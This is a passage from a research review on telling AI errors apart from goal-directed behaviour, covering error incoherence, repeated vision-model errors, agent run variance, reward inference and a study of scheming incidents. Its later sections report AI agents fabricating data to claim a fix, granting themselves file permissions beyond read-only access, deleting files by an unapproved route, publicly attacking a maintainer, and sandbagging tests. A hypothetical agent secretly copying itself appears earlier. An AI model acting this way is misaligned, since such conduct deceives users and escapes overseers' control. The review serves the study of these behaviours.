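Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will tend to fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents, and imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The researchers make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its developers intended. As models become more capable, the first part and the variance may shrink toward zero, but the second part may not, and it would then make up most of the error. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way its developers didn't want. They believe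 their tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so their experiments don't test this case.

The paper lists other limits. Bias is defined only where there is a clear target, so the method can't measure hidden or open-ended goals. The paper also doesn't investigate why errors are less consistent when models reason for longer.

### Objections to the measure

Critics point out that a ratio doesn't show the size of the systematic part. Suppose one model has an error of 0.50 and an error-incoherence of 0.8, and another has 0.05 and 0.2. The first has the larger squared bias, 0.10 compared with 0.04, even though a much smaller share of its error is systematic. Hägele and colleagues accept that they measure what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. That answers the objection only if researchers also report the total error, because readers can then calculate the bias from the two figures.

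A second objection is that a model can vary between runs and still act purposefully within a run. Suppose an agent secretly copies itself to another server in 5 per cent of its runs, each time through a long and competent series of actions, and behaves well in the rest. Its error-incoherence is 0.95, although it is clearly pursuing a goal when it copies itself. A model that settles on one of several rankings while it reasons could behave this way.

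The experiments also don't settle why length and incoherence are correlated. A long argument may make more of the possible answers to a question look plausible than a short one does. If so, longer answers would vary more because of the question, and splitting the answers at the median length would not remove the effect. A model might also write more when it is already undecided. The correlation can still help predict where errors will vary, but it doesn't imply that shorter reasoning would make them consistent.

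The arithmetic above counts against some critics' claim that the result is trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes. A task that a model always fails in the same way contributes only bias, so a model can make more mistakes and still be less incoherent.

Another complaint is that the measure combines failures that have different causes. An agent may delete a file because it lost track of an instruction thousands of tokens earlier, because it didn't check for a backup, or because it cares too little about the file. Only the last cause would be evidence about its goals. Researchers could repeat the instruction just before the decision, or give the agent an easy way to check for a backup, and see which failures disappear.

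Errors on benchmarks may be a poor stand-in for misaligned behaviour. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry has a large bias, but the cause is probably a false belief rather than an intent to mislead. The questions about survival are more relevant to misalignment, but they record models' descriptions of themselves. An agent that hid an unwanted goal by behaving perfectly during tests would produce no errors to analyse. The link between length and inconsistency is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models on tasks with known answers, but much weaker evidence about how future systems will pursue goals.

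### Errors that come back

Two studies of vision found that models mostly repeat the same errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, six models had to follow a spiral line and list its eight coloured dots in order, without explaining their answers. People were right at least 98.6 per cent of the time, however tightly the spiral was wound. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent on the loosest spirals to 20.3 per cent on the tightest, and its errors usually came from jumping to a dot on the next turn of the line.

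Each model did the test three times. Agreement between runs on which images the model got right, measured by the κ used earlier to compare people with networks, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, although eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders.

These κ values exaggerate the consistency somewhat, because they combine easy and hard spirals. Two runs would agree fairly often just by succeeding on loose spirals and failing on tight ones. The third column shows the κ expected if each model's failures were random among spirals of the same tightness.

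κ can also be converted into error-incoherence. If a model's average accuracy is a and its outcomes are scored as right or wrong, its average variance per image is (1 − κ)a(1 − a). Dividing by the error rate gives

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = (1-\kappa)\,a$$

| Model | κ between runs | κ from tightness alone | Average accuracy (per cent) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 0.96 | 0.64 | 33.8 | 0.01 |
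| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.89 | 0.58 | 31.8 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 61.4 | 0.14 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 50.1 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.27 | 78.4 | 0.27 |

Every model was much more consistent than tightness alone would explain. At least 73 per cent of each model's error was systematic. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model and also the most incoherent, much like the better model in the first example.

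*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026) studied an agent that operates simulated phone apps. A small vision model lists the buttons, icons and text in each screenshot, and a language model uses the list to choose an action. If the vision model misread an item in one attempt, it misread the same item in another attempt 73.2 per cent of the time. Independent errors at the same rate would have recurred 30.9 per cent of the time.

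That comparison overstates how much errors repeat, since the vision model used no random sampling and the platform draws repeated screens identically. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the figures were 61.1 and 29.8 per cent, still a large gap. The gap was only 12 points for a vision model from another family, partly because that model missed so many items that even independent errors would often have recurred.

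Xu and Wang also tested whether it helps to know where the errors fall. Using about 2,000 screenshots, they measured how often the vision model misread items, then added random errors at the same rates to the lists on which the language model practised. The agent then completed 52.0 per cent of new tasks. When they used the same screenshots to correct the vision model, the agent completed 80.9 per cent. Correcting the vision model would probably help even if its errors were random, so this comparison doesn't only test whether errors repeat. But simulations that included the vision model's errors were also worse than a second real run at predicting which kinds of task would fail, with a correlation of at most 0.70 compared with 0.90.

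An item that the vision model never lists is especially misleading for goal attribution. An agent that never presses a "confirm" button may seem to avoid commitments when in fact it has no record that the button is there.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

Agents that carry out long tasks fall between these cases. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so about 22 per cent of the total variance came from differences between runs. A minority of tasks accounted for most of the variance between runs, while the typical task's score barely changed from one run to the next.

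Sonnet passed 24 of the tasks at least once, including 12 that it passed every time. It never passed the other 63, which account for about nine tenths of the runs that did not pass. If only a pass counts as success, its error-incoherence is therefore at most about 0.05.

Newer models are not clearly more consistent than older ones. Sediqin and colleagues sorted scores into pass, partial and fail, and Claude Opus 5.5's scores moved between these bands on 38 per cent of 50 tasks, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Opus 5.5 was more consistent than Opus 5. The five models tested there switched between pass and fail on 27.3 to 42.4 per cent of tasks.

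Five runs are also too few to classify a task reliably. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 another five times on 50 of the 87 tasks, 23 tasks changed band, compared with about 13 expected from the first set of runs.

Even the strongest models seldom succeed every time on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks selected for difficulty. Opus 5.5 earned 67.3 per cent of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Because the graders gave partial credit, an average like Astra's could come from similar, incomplete work in every run or from a mixture of excellent and poor runs. An observer would learn much more about the model's errors from the first pattern than from the average.

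### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how finely researchers describe a failure. Suppose an agent's program must pass ten unit tests, and in every run it fails one at random. If the researchers record only whether the whole task succeeded, the agent always fails and its error-incoherence is 0. If they record each test separately, it passes each one 90 per cent of the time, and its error-incoherence is 0.9. Hägele and colleagues scored unit tests separately, which may be one reason they found growing inconsistency in coding while whole-task scores make Sonnet 4.6 look consistent.

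The studies also held different things fixed. The vision models were given the same image each time, but the models tested on GPQA and MMLU were given different worked examples. If certain examples always led a model to the same error, that error would add to the variance on GPQA and MMLU, but it would be consistent in a test that used only those examples.

The rest of the difference probably lies in the tasks. When a model reports what is in an image, its answer depends mainly on one reading of the input, so an error in that reading recurs in every run. By contrast, the small early differences between runs described earlier can grow over a long chain of reasoning or actions. An agent also fails tasks well beyond its ability every time, but perhaps never in the same way. An observer should therefore be most suspicious of an apparent goal when it depends on what an agent perceives, and can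 expect repeated runs to help more when the agent reasons at length.

Nobody has yet tested this explanation on a single set of models. Researchers could give the same agents short perceptual tasks and long coding tasks, and run each task at least 30 times, half with identical prompts and half with reworded ones. They would record the specific error, such as which tests failed or which button the agent missed, and randomly assign limits on reasoning length to find out whether length causes the inconsistency.

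To tell a repeated error from a goal, researchers would also have to vary the agent's goal, as with the button-pressing network described earlier. If an agent still doesn't press "confirm" when told to complete a purchase, the omission is more likely a fault in reading the screen than a preference.

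## What an error model for AI systems would need to capture

An agent that never presses "confirm" may be unable to find the button, may believe it has already pressed it, or may not want to commit itself. The Boltzmann model has one number, beta, for everything that comes between a goal and an action, so it can't tell these cases apart. A model made for AI systems would need more terms:

$$P(a \mid g, c, b, x, s)$$

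An error model for AI systems would need to give the probability of action a given the agent's goal g, its competence c at this kind of task, its beliefs b, the context x and the random seed s, a number that fixes the random choices made in sampling. To infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, an observer has to measure the other terms independently of that behaviour.

| Term | How researchers could measure it |
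|---|---|
| Goal | Set it by instruction or training, then check it in situations where rival goals would lead to different actions |
| Competence | Record success rates on similar tasks whose goal is known |
| Beliefs | Question separate copies of the model, train probes on its internal activity, and keep records of what it was shown |
| Context | Reword and reformat the same task, and alter the text the model has already written |
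| Random seed | Repeat the run with everything else fixed |

If the seed and the order of the computer's additions are fixed, the same input always leads to the same action, and each action has a probability of 0 or 1. Observers seldom know the seed, so they average over many runs.

### What the terms must allow for

An error model has to let competence vary by task, because a single beta can make a lack of skill look like a lack of interest. It also has to let context affect choices even when the options stay the same. If reformatting a prompt typically moves a network's choices by 20 percentage points, then choosing option A 60 per cent of the time in a single format is weak evidence that the network prefers A, however many choices are recorded.

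The model also has to allow for an agent that is confident and wrong. It would do this by replacing the true value of each action in the usual softmax with the value the agent expects, given its beliefs. Beta can then be high even when the agent is wrong, because the agent reliably does what would be best if its beliefs were true.

An observer learns less from extra runs when copies of a network repeat the same errors. If ten copies of the agent at the junction turn left, the Boltzmann model with a beta of 2 favours the left-hand goal by about 485 million to 1, provided the turns are treated as independent. But if every copy would make the same error, nine of the turns add no evidence, and the odds are only 7.4 to 1.

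An error model needs to give rare but disastrous failures a minimum probability. If it gives a Go program at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain kind of blunder, however bad the blunder is, then seeing one can raise the odds that the program is trying to lose by a factor of at most 1,000. The right minimum depends on who chooses the inputs, since a blunder that hardly ever happens in ordinary games may happen in most games against an opponent trained to cause it.

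Finally, the observer's list of goals has to include combinations of goals and the possibility that the agent has no goal. Because the probabilities on the list add up to one, an observer who lists only single goals may become confident in one of them when the agent is trading off two or merely repeating a habit.

No existing model meets all these requirements, but several measure one or two of the terms.

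### Predicting a whole task from its parts

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures competence separately. It asks how far a model uses the abilities it has when someone gives it a goal. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. There were four main tasks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had random errors of about 10 per cent.
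- Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- Build those two towers step by step, although 20 per cent of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appeared.
- Do the same without being told the heights.

The researchers also tested the parts of these tasks, such as estimating one block's height or building a tower to order. They then simulated an agent that made errors like the model's own on each part but otherwise used its abilities fully. The score is

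$$\text{Goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{predicted result} - \text{random result}}$$

Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm. If the simulated agent averages 16.8 cm and the real model averages 16.2 cm, they beat random choice by 1.8 cm and 1.2 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

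Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. With one reading each, a block of 8.0 cm measures taller than one of 8.5 cm about a third of the time, compared with about a tenth of the time with nine readings each.

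To check whether long conversations were the cause, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the predicted level.

The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and the newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length because they often made up the environment's replies.

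### What a shortfall can mean

Suppose a model passes three subtasks 95, 90 and 90 per cent of the time, but completes the whole task only 40 per cent of the time. If the steps were independent, it would complete the whole task about 77 per cent of the time.

Dependence between the steps can't explain this. Steps that fail 5, 10 and 10 per cent of the time can spoil at most 25 per cent of attempts, so success could not fall below 0.75 if each step worked as well as it did alone. Chance could matter in a small test, since a model with a true rate of 0.77 would succeed at most twice in five attempts about 8 per cent of the time. With 30 attempts, 12 successes would be far too few to be bad luck. That still leaves several explanations:

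- The model puts less effort into each step when there are several.
- The whole task needs a skill that nobody tested, such as deciding what to do next. A fourth step with a success rate of 0.52 would account for the entire gap.
- The later steps are harder than they were in the tests, because the model has to work from its own imperfect results.
- The longer prompt, or its wording, interferes with a step the model can otherwise do.
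- The model has a false belief, for instance that it has already finished.
- Training has given it a competing aim, such as keeping its answers short.

Only low effort or a competing aim would be evidence about the model's goals. The block experiments make some of the other explanations less likely. The researchers found in the logs that the models nearly always had the right approach to combining the steps, although in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also acknowledge that training a model to finish promptly could conflict directly with careful measurement. In that case, a model might score low on the stated goal because it is strongly pursuing another one.

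### Recovering the reward a model was trained on

The block experiments start from a known goal and measure how well a model pursues it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian version on language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic text, using a reward based on a classifier's toxicity score. They then tried to infer that reward by comparing what each model wrote before and after training.

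For each prompt, they assumed that the trained model preferred its own text, o⁺, to the original model's text, o⁻, with probability

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,[R(o^+)-R(o^-)]\big)}$$

The formula is a softmax over two options, with α, which is fixed in advance, in place of beta. The reward R is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the text, and the method gives a probability distribution over the weights. The formula treats each pair of texts as a choice, although each model generated its own text and did not choose between the two.

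The inferred reward ranked the trained model's text higher in 75 per cent of pairs with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, and in 77 per cent with one of 8 billion. It distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately, scoring the harmless text higher in about 83 per cent of pairs with the smaller model and 92 per cent with the larger. In a second test, on helpfulness, it ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly for both models.

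Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. A new model trained on the reward inferred after one round learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent. The distribution also narrowed with each round, which they take as evidence that the true reward was becoming clearer. But a distribution also narrows when the error model is wrong, as it does for an observer who repeatedly sees an agent with a false belief turn left. The training test is better evidence because it shows how a model behaves when trained on the inferred reward.

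Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a model before and after training, but with a different choice rule:

$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(\tau \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,\tau)/\beta\big)$$

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving response τ to prompt x, and π_E is the trained model's. Beta works in reverse in this formula, so a higher value means the reward changes behaviour less. Suppose the original model puts a disclaimer in 10 per cent of its answers and the trained model in 30 per cent. The inferred reward is then 1.35β higher with a disclaimer than without one.

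The rule is useful for an error model because mistakes the original model already made are part of π₀, so they are not interpreted as preferences. But mistakes the model picked up during later training will look like part of its objective.

Beigi and colleagues estimated the reward by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contained four from the original model. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones, although their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to those of the models trained on the true rewards 46 to 49 per cent of the time.

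They also broke the inferred reward into components to find those behind reward hacking, such as padding an answer. This worked fairly well, but they needed labelled examples of that hacking, typically 100 to 500. The method would therefore be less useful against a kind of hacking that nobody had anticipated.

The researchers knew the true objective in both studies, which makes these much better tests than most. But the setting favoured their choice rules. Standard preference training rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the original model, and a model that reaches the optimum of this training follows exactly the formula that Beigi and colleagues assume. Both studies also used single responses to prompts. The results therefore show that researchers can recover much of a training reward when they have the original model and a nearly correct choice rule, but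 not that they can infer the goal of an agent that misreads screens or loses track of a long task.

### Actions that don't follow from beliefs

An observer who has measured an agent's beliefs can check whether its actions make sense given those beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, which Arghal and colleagues had tested in grids. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and it made 3,194 moves over 200 attempts.

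They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each square. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model gives up by not making the best move for its beliefs:

$$\text{Gap} = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}_b[V(a)]$$

V is the value of the square that a move leads to, and the average is over the model's possible positions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. Suppose the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to being in a square where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and 30 per cent to being in a square where those values are swapped. Going left then has an expected value of 0.7 and going right 0.3, so going right leaves a gap of 0.4.

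The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning did not seem to give it a more accurate representation of the grid. The probe identified the model's exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model turns information into action rather than from missing information.

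The evidence for this is weak because the estimated values are poor. They predicted only 29 per cent of new moves when the model did not reason first and 45 per cent when it did, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. The method also assumed that the model's beliefs about its position were correct, so if the model moved left because it was wrong about where it was, the method counted that as a preference for the square on the left. The model's beliefs were estimated separately, but only after the values had been inferred, so that estimate could not correct the error.

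Other parts of the study don't depend on the values. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. That is a very small sample, and the question may have prompted the model to use information it had not used when choosing the move. Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. In the decisions where they had also asked about the grid, the model changed its preferred move 682 times, but the accuracy of its answers about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases.

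The model's own text strongly affected its choice of move. When the researchers inserted a sentence into that text claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70 per cent. Even when that probability was 95 per cent or above, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time. For a model that reasons in writing, the context therefore includes every sentence it has written so far, and a single sentence may determine what it does.

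### Telling malfunction from intent

Investigators of real incidents usually have much less evidence. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that a system's developers or users don't share. They also counted behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. After filtering the posts twice with language models and removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

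Claude Opus 4.6 scored each post from 0 to 9 and was told to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. A score of 5, the minimum for inclusion, meant that ordinary explanations were less plausible than scheming or something related to it. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. On a test set of 52 posts, agreement between two human experts was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. Readers therefore draw similar conclusions from the same screenshot, but nobody knew the true causes, so those conclusions could not be checked.

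The way the posts were selected also makes malfunctions look deliberate. Suppose people use AI agents 500 million times in five months, and one session in a million contains an ordinary error that looks like deceit. That would produce 500 striking screenshots without any scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to exclude such errors, but the screenshot often doesn't contain enough information to do so.

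In one incident, Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user that it had saved some files when their contents existed only in its context, and the user lost the data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as strategic deception, but a false belief about what it had saved would produce the same messages. In another incident, an AI system that could not delete some files in the usual way found a different way to do it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this both as a misaligned action and as a possible attempt to protect its goal of completing the task.

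Some reports include the model's explanation after the user confronted it. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault, then made up data to support the claim. It later wrote that it did so "so you'd stop being angry". Such explanations are weak evidence of a motive, because the model writes them in response to an accusation and may have no access to what caused the earlier action.

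Text written before the action is better evidence. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, noted in its reasoning that it had permission only to read files, then gave itself wider permissions and wrote a file. This rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that it lacked information about the restriction. But the model that walked into walls could also report the obstacle correctly, so an agent can have the relevant information without acting on it. In other cases, the agent's reasoning suggested a false belief, as when Gemini treated a real request as a test or a role-play. An agent that believes nothing is at stake may do things it otherwise wouldn't.

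The highest-scoring incident, with 8 out of 9, involved an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such behaviour, so it is less likely that the agent was following instructions. The sequence of actions suggests a purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the agent was trying to get its code accepted or imitating the way people behave in online disputes. Investigators could test this by rerunning copies of the agent from the moment of rejection and giving some of them another way to get the code accepted.

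### The cost of extra terms

Every term added to an error model gives an observer another way to explain the same action. Suppose a coding agent skips a security check, and an observer initially thinks the agent is as likely to care about security as not. An agent that cares, knows how to do the check and knows that nobody has done it will skip it 5 per cent of the time. Any other agent will skip it 90 per cent of the time.

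If the observer assumes that the agent is able and well informed, one skipped check makes him 95 per cent sure that it doesn't care. Now suppose he allows a 50 per cent chance that the agent can't do the check, and then also a 30 per cent chance that it wrongly believes another program has done it. If inability and false beliefs persist from one occasion to the next, the probability that the agent doesn't care about security is as follows:

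| What the observer allows for | After one skipped check (per cent) | After ten (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Slips only | 95 | Over 99.9 |
| Slips and inability | 65 | 67 |
| Slips, inability and a false belief | 60 | 61 |

The fuller models describe more agents correctly, but they make the observer's evidence nearly useless, and seeing the agent skip more checks hardly helps. He can recover the lost information by separately measuring whether the agent can do the check and whether it knew the check was needed. If the agent does the check well in other projects when told to, and its records show that it knew nobody had done this one, his estimate can return to 95 per cent after one skipped check. If tests show that the agent can't do the check, his estimate returns to 50 per cent, and he knows that the skipped checks are not evidence about its goal.

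These measurements help only if the agent tries equally hard in the tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models did worse on a test when a high score would have made developers less likely to use them. In the example with three subtasks, a model that deliberately failed subtasks often enough to lower its predicted success rate to 0.40 would appear to be using its abilities fully. Because an agent may fail a test only because it didn't try, researchers should measure competence under several goals, including some that give the agent a reason to do well, and use the best result as a lower limit on its ability.
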